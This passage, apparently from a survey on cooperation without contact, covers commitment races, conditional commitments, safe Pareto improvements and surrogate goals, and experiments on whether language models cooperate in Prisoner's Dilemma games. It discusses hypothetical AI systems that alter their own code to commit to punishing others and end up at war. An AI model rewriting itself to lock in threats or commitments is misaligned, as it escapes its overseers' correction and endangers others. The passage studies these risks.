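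5. Agents that commit in ignorance of each other may make incompatible commitments, with disastrous results for everyone.

Kokotajlo illustrates the fifth step by imagining two advanced AI systems that think briefly about game theory and then alter themselves to punish bullies severely. They have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying, so when they meet many years later, each sees the other's reasonable request as an attack, and they end up in all-out war.

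The race also affects updateless agents, even though they don't give in just because they have observed a threat. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making a great many commitments at once, so agents have a reason to do it as soon as possible. An updateless agent also can't work out every logical fact beforehand, so it has to decide how long to think about game theory and what other programs do before it settles on its policy. It may commit to something foolish if it doesn't think for long enough. But if it thinks for too long, it may discover that another agent has already committed to going straight, and its best policy may then be to swerve.

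Agents can race to commit first without sharing a clock. In Kokotajlo's account, each agent learns about the others in its own subjective time, and the outcome depends on which commitments it knows about when it chooses. Suppose Column lives a billion years after Row, beyond Row's horizon. If Row works out that Column will insist on most of the gains from an acausal trade, and settles for the rest, Column has won the race. Kokotajlo thinks the pressure to commit first is especially strong in acausal trade because distant agents decide by examining each other's reasoning, which makes bluffing impossible.

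A causal decision theorist has no reason to join the race, since neither committing nor giving in would affect a distant agent. The race therefore arises from the same theories that make distant cooperation possible. An agent that treats its choice as linked to a distant prediction can gain from that link, but other agents can also use the link to pressure it.

### Whether clever agents would avoid the race

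One objection is that any capable agent would see the danger and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that the incentive to commit early applies before the agent has done the thinking that would reveal the danger. Another objection is that an agent persuaded to commit early would also fall for many other bad arguments for acting at once, and so would be too incompetent to do much harm. Kokotajlo is less sure how to answer this. He hopes it is true but wouldn't rely on it.

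Damaging fights and threats are also fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo points out that people can't commit themselves at will, whereas an AI system might only need to change its code. Some AI systems might also be harder to retaliate against, or care less about their reputation. He recalls once resolving to be updateless from then on, and is glad he couldn't bind himself. He isn't certain that commitment races are a serious problem, though in 2020 he added that they were among the most important things to think about.

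In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed that a superintelligent agent could resist influence from a distant agent by not simulating it until after making its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and withdrew that argument. An agent that commits first can't be pressured by what the simulation would have shown, but it also can't use that information to avoid a clash. If both agents do this, each commits without knowing what the other has committed to, and neither can then back down. The author still thought the proposal might keep a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating into disaster.

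### Commitments that depend on the other side's

A driver could commit to swerving if the other driver's program would also swerve, and to going straight otherwise. If both drivers make this commitment and can read each other's programs, they can both swerve. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, study conditional commitments in which agents also decide what to reveal about themselves.

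In one example, a country offers another a share of a disputed territory without knowing how strong the other's army is. If it thinks the army is probably weak, it offers too little, and a strong country refuses and goes to war. The strong country could let in inspectors to prove its strength, but they would also discover its weak point, which the first country could then attack. The strong country can solve this problem with a conditional commitment to admit inspectors only if the first country's own commitment rules out an attack and guarantees an acceptable share once the inspectors report.

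DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for commitments like these. Any achievable payoffs can arise in equilibrium if each player gets at least as much as the others could limit that player to without revealing their private information. If one player submits a different commitment, the others punish that player and reveal nothing to them. The theorem assumes that agents can make their workings fully visible to each other, and DiGiovanni and Clifton present it as an upper limit on what cooperation could achieve.

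Making a commitment conditional helps less when the other side may already have committed. A driver who has promised to go straight against anyone who won't swerve will crash into a driver who threw out the steering wheel earlier. The promise could exempt drivers who have already committed, but that would reward them for committing. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), describes the same problem with two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. Because each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before noticing the conflict. Each could promise to back down if both have made the demand, but it may fear that the other would exploit this promise and so make its demand unconditional.

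Even programs that can read each other perfectly may clash if their authors misjudge each other. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give the example of two AI assistants arranging a meeting for their employers:

| Slot both assistants choose | First employer's payoff | Second employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
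| Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| No common slot | 0 | 0 |

Each employer can submit a rigid program, which always insists on their favourite slot, or a flexible one, which yields only to a rigid program. Suppose each employer assigns probability r to the other submitting a flexible program. The rigid program is worth 3r. The flexible program is worth 1 − r, because it gets 1 by yielding to a rigid program but clashes with another flexible one. If r is above 1/4, the rigid program is better. If both employers choose it for this reason, both assistants insist and the meeting never takes place.

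### Commitments that stay open to new possibilities

An agent that commits early may not have thought of every relevant possibility. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin ask what an updateless agent should do when it later thinks of one that would have changed its original policy.

In one version of Chicken, a predictor moves first. Alice sees its move before she chooses, but the predictor has already foreseen her whole policy and made its best reply. If her policy is to go straight whatever the predictor does, the predictor swerves and she gets 1. If her policy is to swerve whenever the predictor goes straight, it goes straight and she gets −1. An updateless Alice therefore commits to going straight.

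Now suppose that some predictors are "crazy" and go straight whatever Alice's policy is. If she gives this probability c, always going straight is worth

(1 − c) − 10c = 1 − 11c,

while giving way to a predictor who goes straight is worth −1. With the payoffs used here, always going straight is better only if c is below 2/11, or about 18%.

Alice may have committed before she thought of crazy predictors, and the possibility may occur to her only when she sees a predictor go straight. A closed-minded updateless agent ignores the new idea and goes straight. An open-minded one asks what probability it should have assigned to the idea at the start, and follows the policy that would then have looked best. If Alice is open-minded and decides that c should have been 1/2, always going straight was worth −4.5, so she swerves. She is still updateless, because she doesn't treat the predictor's move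 as evidence that this predictor is crazy. The move only made her aware of a possibility she had missed.

This makes her exploitable. A normal predictor can foresee that going straight will make her think of crazy predictors and swerve, so it goes straight and gets 1, while she gets −1. If she had been closed-minded, it would have swerved. Alice could refuse to revise her policy whenever revising it would let others exploit her, but by her own improved judgement she would then be following a policy worth −4.5 instead of −1. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both avoid exploitation and follow its improved judgement, and they would rather accept some exploitation.

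Open-mindedness therefore makes hasty commitments less dangerous, but it doesn't end the race. Agents can still gain by being the first to do something strange enough to change what others consider possible. Macé and colleagues also note that an open-minded agent might sometimes want to become closed-minded, for instance because others can simulate a fixed policy more easily, which makes it a more effective commitment.

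### Refusing unfair offers at random

Another remedy is to make unfair demands unprofitable without always rejecting them. Suppose Row proposes how to divide 10 and Column can accept or refuse. If Column refuses, both get nothing. Column thinks 5 each is fair. Row will offer almost nothing if Column accepts any amount above zero, but if Column always refuses less than 5, even a small disagreement about what is fair leaves both with nothing.

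Column can instead accept a low offer with a probability just small enough that Row doesn't gain by making it. If Row offers x and keeps 10 − x, that probability is just under 5/(10 − x).

| Offer to Column | Row keeps if Column accepts | Column accepts with probability just under | Column expects just under |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 5/6 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 7 | 5/7 | 2.14 |
| 1 | 9 | 5/9 | 0.56 |

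For example, if Column accepts an offer of 3 with probability 0.7, Row expects 4.9, which is less than the 5 it would get from an even split. A Row that honestly believes it deserves 6 still reaches a deal about five times in six.

Once Row has offered 3, Column gets 3 by accepting and nothing by refusing, so a causal decision theorist who isn't bound to the policy will accept. An updateless agent can follow the policy without outside help. But the policy deters only proposers who foresee it, and one who has already committed to offering 3 will not improve the offer. Against such a proposer, Column gets about 2.14 on average by following the policy, instead of the 3 it would get by always accepting.

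It also protects any standard of fairness Column has, including a greedy one. Suppose Column decides that its fair share is 8. It then accepts an even split with probability just under 2/5, so Row expects slightly less than 2 from offering 5 and exactly 2 from offering 8. If Row maximises its expected payoff, it offers 8. Agents can therefore race to fix their standards of fairness, just as drivers race to throw away their steering wheels.

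### Two reasonable standards of fairness

Agents can clash over fairness even if neither is greedy. Kokotajlo's warring AI systems disagree because one follows the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, and the other follows the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain.

Suppose Row and Column can each gain up to 10. Column can gain the full 10 as long as Row gains no more than 5, but each unit Row gains above 5 reduces Column's gain by 2.

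| Standard | Row's gain | Column's gain | Product of the gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 6.67 | 6.67 | 44.4 |

Row can argue that each side should get two-thirds of its maximum. Column can argue that it loses twice as much as Row gains from the last 1.67 of Row's demand. If Row insists on 6.67 and Column on 10, their demands are incompatible. If each has also committed to punish anyone who asks for more than its own standard allows, both may end up with nothing or worse. Either standard would have given each of them at least 5.

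More thought may not settle the dispute, because both solutions follow from plausible principles. Agents in contact might notice the disagreement before they commit, but distant civilisations can only guess each other's standards. If they fail to agree on a trade, they lose only the gains from it, but Kokotajlo worries that they could also commit to punishing each other.

### Making disagreement less costly

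Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed safe Pareto improvements in 2022 as a way to limit the damage when bargaining fails. A Pareto improvement makes someone better off and nobody worse off. A safe Pareto improvement changes how agents bargain so that all of them do at least as well as they would have otherwise, whatever strategies they started with.

For example, suppose two sides would fight over a territory worth 10. The first has a 60% chance of winning, and each side would lose 2 by fighting, whoever wins. The first side can then expect 4 from fighting, and the second 2. If they instead hold a lottery that gives the first side a 60% chance of the territory, the first can expect 6 and the second 4. They don't have to agree on who deserves the territory, only that the lottery gives them the same odds as the war.

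DiGiovanni's agenda also describes "surrogate goals". An agent designs its successor to care about something new, such as preserving a worthless pile of sand, and to give in to threats against the sand as readily as to threats against its real interests. If a threat against the sand is slightly easier to carry out, others will threaten the sand instead. They can extract about as much as before, but if bargaining fails, they destroy only sand.

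DiGiovanni and colleagues study programs that renegotiate. Each program has a default strategy. If both can renegotiate and their defaults would produce a wasteful outcome, each proposes a replacement that is no worse for either side. If the proposals match, the programs adopt the replacement. Otherwise, they follow their defaults. The two assistants who clash over slots 1 and 2 could both propose slot 3, which gives each employer 1 instead of 0.

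But the programs might propose different replacements, bringing back the original disagreement. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this by having each program announce a whole set of acceptable replacements, which can depend on the other program. If the two sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap, meaning that no other outcome there is better for everyone. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, no player loses by accepting replacements up to a particular level. That level is each player's lowest payoff in any efficient outcome of the whole game. It is 1 for each employer and −1 for each driver in Chicken, which is what a driver gets by giving way. Two drivers committed to going straight could reach it with a shared lottery in which they crash with probability 1/10 and otherwise both swerve.

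The drivers would prefer to replace a crash with both swerving, which pays each of them 0. But a driver who expected this would have no reason to give way, since giving way pays only −1. If the replacement were worth −1 instead, a driver whose opponent was certain to go straight would gain nothing by standing firm.

### Demands that rise when conflict is cheap

Even a replacement worth −1 can change how the drivers behave. Let s be the probability that the other driver goes straight. In ordinary Chicken, going straight is worth 1 − 11s and swerving is worth −s, so going straight is better only if s is below 1/10. If the drivers replace every crash with an outcome worth −1 to each of them, going straight is worth 1 − 2s and is better for any s below 1. Two drivers who would otherwise have swerved and got 0 might now both go straight and get −1.

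In his agenda, DiGiovanni acknowledges this weakness in the 2024 programs. They offer the fallback unconditionally, so the other side has little to lose by bargaining harder. He thinks a program could instead offer the fallback only to agents that have not raised their demands in response, but he has not yet formally confirmed that this works.

What counts as raising a demand is also unclear. Suppose an agent demands 60% whether or not the other side takes part in the safe improvement, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known beforehand that the other side wouldn't take part. The prospect of a safe improvement has then raised its demand. DiGiovanni leaves open whether agents should insist on ruling out this kind of increase too.

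The guarantee also assumes that agents commit independently and can verify how each other's programs would have responded to different programs. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument may survive without independent commitments, but he says this still needs checking. Surrogate goals may avoid the need for such detailed verification, but they may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that rushes to commit could therefore lose the chance to use them.

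Finding a safe improvement can require a lot of thought, and agents in a hurry to commit may not take the time to look for one. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study safe improvements based on commitments that others can verify afterwards. They give efficient methods for deciding whether such an improvement exists in some cases, and prove that the problem is computationally hard in others.

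The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on conflict between AI systems, published DiGiovanni's agenda in April 2026. The group reports in its *Summer Update 2026* that it has begun testing whether AI models are willing to make commitments that would rule out safe improvements later.

Civilisations beyond each other's horizon couldn't verify any of these arrangements. Each would have to predict whether the other had left room to renegotiate and what it would accept. The fallback DiGiovanni and colleagues propose is easier to guess than a fair division, because it depends only on which efficient outcome is worst for each side. But to work it out, each side would still need to know what the other values.

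## Experiments with people and language models

Most arguments for cooperation without contact assume that agents treat their own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. Psychologists have tested whether people reason this way, and more recently researchers have run similar tests on language models.

### Cooperation that stops when the other's move is known

Suppose Row would defect if it knew that Column had cooperated, and also if it knew that Column had defected. By the "sure-thing principle" of the statistician Leonard Savage, Row should then defect even when it doesn't know Column's move. Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, found that many people break this rule. They defected when they knew the other player's move, whichever it was, but cooperated when they didn't know it.

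CDT recommends defecting in all three situations. But EDT can recommend the whole pattern, because Row's choice can be evidence about Column's move only while Row doesn't know that move.

Shafir and Tversky are less charitable and think people often fail to work through each possibility separately when they are uncertain. They explain choices in Newcomb's problem the same way. They also discuss "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if they could influence something already settled, without really believing they can. A model without evidential reasoning, in which people estimate the value of each option from a few imagined outcomes, also reproduces the pattern.

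A more precise test would vary how strongly the two players' choices are correlated. An evidential reasoner should cooperate only when the correlation is above a threshold that depends on the payoffs. This is easy to test on a language model, because an experimenter can tell it how similar the other player is, then repeat the question with a different degree of similarity.

### Language models usually defect

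*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the baseline. It had six language models play each other in four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here. In the one-shot games, all the recent models defected consistently, whether or not they reasoned at length before answering.

The experiment also added arrangements that can make cooperation advantageous. Tewolde reports the scores below in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, on a scale where 0 is universal defection and 1 is full cooperation.

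| Arrangement | What it adds | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.072 |
| Reputation, longer record | The partner's past games, and those of its past partners | 0.227 |
| Reputation, shorter record | The partner's own past games | 0.321 |
| Repetition | Further rounds with the same partner | 0.587 |
| Mediation | A third party that moves for those who delegate to it | 0.695 |
| Contracts | Payments that depend on what each player does | 0.801 |

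All of these arrangements work causally, so a CDT agent could use any of them. Tewolde and colleagues prove that under each one, the players can reach in equilibrium any outcome that they all strictly prefer to a Nash equilibrium of the original game. The models' scores still differ widely, so players can fail to find a cooperative equilibrium that exists. Tewolde suggests that contracts work well because they make the new incentives explicit, whereas a model has to interpret a partner's history before it can use reputation.

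He also describes simulations in which models that earn more become more common. Without any added arrangement, the score falls to 0.021, because selection removes GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperates. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the score rises to at least 0.99.

An evidential reasoner would also defect in the one-shot game if it had no good reason to think that the other player was similar, so defecting doesn't show that a model is a causal decision theorist.

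### Telling models how similar they are

Kundu and colleagues, who proposed the b-similarity equilibrium, gave nine models this missing information. They described the dilemma with the usual payoffs, told each model to maximise its own points, and told it that the other agent's decision-making was "X% similar" to its own. They defined this as how similarly the two agents reason and reach conclusions in the same strategic problem, and added that the other agent had the same information. X ran from 0 to 100 in steps of 10, and they collected ten answers at each level.

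Explaining what similarity meant mattered because an earlier prompt said only that the model was X% similar to its opponent. The model sometimes took this to mean a general resemblance, sometimes a chance that the two answers would match, and sometimes a chance that both came from the same probability distribution.

| Model | Cooperation as the score rises from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Rises from none to full, with a sharp final switch |
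| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Rises from none to full over several levels |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Rises from none to full |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% when the score is 80%, then falls to zero |
| GPT 5.4 mini | None at any score |
| GPT-4o | Mixed at every score, rising slowly |

The six models that moved from full defection to full cooperation completed the change at scores between 60% and 80%. This roughly matches evidential reasoning, under which the threshold for cooperating is 50% if a player that doesn't copy the model's choice defects, and 75% if that player makes the opposite choice. The models' written reasoning contains both calculations. At a score of 40%, Qwen defected after assuming that a player who didn't copy would defect. At 80%, Claude cooperated in one answer after a calculation that fits a player who makes the opposite choice.

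With ten answers per level, a rate near 70% could easily be off by 15 percentage points. Claude's fall to zero is harder to attribute to chance, and no evidential calculation supports it, since cooperation should be most attractive at 100%. In some answers, Claude argued that two identical reasoners would both notice that defection dominates and would therefore both defect, which may explain the fall. GPT 5.4 mini argued this way even at 100%. Causal decision theorists give the same answer to Hofstadter.

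Claude used both kinds of argument at a score of 80%, and Gemma did so at 60%. Neither model applied one decision theory consistently. They seem to have drawn on several familiar arguments, using different ones in different runs.

Another language model sorted the written reasoning into 17 kinds of justification. Maximising one's own payoff was an important justification for every model. Superrational reasoning became more common as the score rose and appeared in up to 96% of answers, while concern for the players' combined payoff was mostly absent. The models that cooperated therefore generally presented cooperation as the selfish choice. Written reasoning may not reveal what produced an answer, but the models' choices also changed with the payoffs, largely as their stated calculations would predict.

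### Changing the payoffs, the wording and the game

Multiplying every payoff by 3 or by 10 should not affect an expected-utility calculation, and the models' behaviour stayed qualitatively the same. Making cooperation more valuable should lower the similarity required for it. When Kundu and colleagues raised the payoff for mutual cooperation to 5 and the payoff for defecting alone to 6, the predicted threshold fell from 50% to 20%. With payoffs of 10 and 11, it fell to 10%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma moved in the predicted direction, and almost always cooperated once the similarity score reached somewhere between 10% and 30%. GPT 5.4 mini still never cooperated.

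More reasoning also brought Gemini closer to the prediction. At its highest reasoning setting, it switched sharply from defection to cooperation at about 50%, while at its low setting the change was much more gradual.

Other changes had effects that the theory doesn't predict. The researchers reworded the prompt to say how "different" or "dissimilar" the players were, so 80% similar became 20% different. Gemini's choices hardly changed, but Claude now always defected, and Gemma cooperated only when the stated difference was zero.

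Cooperation also fell in a game where three players could each keep one unit or contribute it to a pool, which was multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally. DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, and Claude never contributed at all. A player who contributes loses 0.5 units after getting its own share back and gains 0.5 for each other player who follows, so the threshold for contributing is still a 50% chance that each of the others follows. Kundu and colleagues point out that at 50%, both others follow only 25% of the time, but a player doesn't need both to follow. The drop in cooperation suggests that agents like these might not readily cooperate with enormous numbers of distant partners, because the case for doing so depends on adding up many weak links between one agent's choice and the others'.

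In Chicken, with the payoffs given earlier, most of the models swerved about 90% of the time when they had no score, and any score tended to make them swerve more. But at a score of 0%, Gemma always went straight. The reasoning was that a completely different driver would not make the same choice, so going straight was safe. Both drivers get the same score, however, so two copies of Gemma that reasoned this way would crash.

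### Scores that mean nothing

A similarity score is a reason to cooperate only if it is evidence about how the other player will choose. To test whether models' choices reflect this, Kundu and colleagues told the models where the score supposedly came from. Seven of the sources were published sets of questions, on subjects such as moral dilemmas, personality and expert knowledge, and one was a test based on the Prisoner's Dilemma itself. Two more were random die rolls and coin tosses that an outside process had assigned to each model.

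The source of the scores made surprisingly little difference, although the prompt encouraged the models to consider its relevance. Gemini and Claude cooperated more at higher scores even when the scores came from coin tosses. Only DeepSeek and Gemma identified the random scores as meaningless, and even they cooperated in about 25% and 67% of cases, respectively, when a random score was 100%. A model might have other evidence that its opponent resembles it, but a coin toss shouldn't add to that evidence. In the earlier experiment, Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when told that a score existed but was unavailable.

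People may make a similar mistake. Kundu and colleagues cite a 2004 study in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

The researchers also calculated real similarity scores from the models' answers to four sets of questions. In a second version, each model read another model's answers and reasoning and judged how similar that model was to itself. It didn't see its own answers or know what the score was for. The models then played the dilemma with these scores. An average payoff of 1 means that everyone defected, and 2 means that everyone cooperated.

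| Source of the score | Average payoff with calculated scores | Average payoff with the models' own judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Personality questions | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Newcomb-like problems | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Expert knowledge | 1.02 | 1.62 |

The models often disagreed on the expert questions, so their calculated similarity scores were low and nearly all of them defected. When they judged similarity themselves, they rated each other as very similar and mostly cooperated.

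The high payoffs don't show that the models were right to cooperate. In most of these tests, the score was just the proportion of identical answers, which can be high even if neither model's answer is evidence about the other's.

### Shared identity and shared reasoning

Models might also cooperate with similar players out of something like group loyalty. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel separated this from evidential reasoning in a study of seven models and more than 200,000 decisions. A model faced either a copy of itself or a stranger, whose choices could be correlated with its own. Models cooperated as much with a correlated stranger as with a correlated copy. This suggests that cooperation depends on whether a model expects the other player to choose as it does, and that being the same model matters only as a sign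 of this. The result fits both EDT and FDT better than it fits group loyalty.

Models that are actually similar inside also tend to cooperate more. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* compared how 276 pairs of models represent information internally and had the pairs play eight games. Pairs with more similar representations cooperated significantly more, even after allowing for differences in size and performance. But the link was strongest in the models' early layers, which suggests that a shared grasp of words and meanings was important. Such pairs may understand each other better, which would help them cooperate without either model treating its own choice as evidence of the other's.

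In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) let models infer similarity for themselves. They report that models planning optimally in simple social dilemmas consistently settle into stable cooperation. They explain this cooperation using the embedded agents described earlier, which treat their own decisions as evidence about similar partners.

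The models had different information from those in *CoopEval*, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the defection there. Kundu and colleagues explain that the agents in the newer experiments see complete records of earlier play, either with each other or separately against the same opponents. Agents that have played each other may be cooperating out of ordinary reciprocity. Separate play is a cleaner test because agents that have never met can't be repaying each other, though each can still see how similar the other's behaviour is to its own. Of these experiments, it is also the closest to the situation of distant civilisations, but it still requires some way for each agent's record to reach the other.

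### Stated attitudes and real stakes

A model's opinion about decision theory may differ from what it does in a game. Oesterheld and colleagues compiled questions about Newcomb-like problems to test whether a model leans towards CDT or EDT. Kundu and colleagues report that Oesterheld's group found more favourable attitudes to EDT in more capable models. Anthropic found the same correlation in 2026 when it evaluated its model Claude Opus 4.7. More capable models also differ in their training, so the correlation doesn't establish that better reasoning leads to EDT.

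The trend is compatible with other research, cited in *CoopEval*, in which models with stronger reasoning cooperated less in social dilemmas. A model can regard its choice as evidence about similar players and still defect against a player it knows nothing about.

Choices in a game are better evidence than stated opinions, but in these experiments the payoffs are only numbers in a prompt. The models can also recognise the game. When Kundu and colleagues replaced the payoffs with a ranking of the outcomes, the models usually filled in the standard numbers. Their choices may therefore reflect text about the Prisoner's Dilemma in their training data, and they could act differently in an unfamiliar situation with the same structure.

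*More at Stake* (2026) tested five models in the repeated dilemma and found that the scale of the payoffs can affect cooperation. When no payoff was above 1, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini did the reverse. Under both CDT and EDT, changing only the units of the payoffs should not change a choice. The language of the prompt also affected cooperation, so a rate measured in one version of the game may not hold in another.

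The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues that toy experiments on current models can't provide robust evidence about how advanced agents will behave in real settings. The foundation would rather study particular properties of agents and their effects. Kundu and colleagues likewise warn that their results may not last, especially if later models evaluate the source of a similarity score more critically.

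These experiments test only some of the proposed ways to cooperate. The players never see each other's code, so the experiments don't test cooperation by proof or simulation. They also don't test whether agents treat a single game as one round in logical time, race to commit first, or trade with partners whose existence and values they have to infer.

They also can't distinguish EDT from FDT, because both recommend cooperating with a player who reasons in the same way. To tell the two theories apart, an experimenter could give models the earlier case of two players who share an unknown temperament but otherwise decide independently. EDT recommends cooperating in that case, while FDT recommends defecting.
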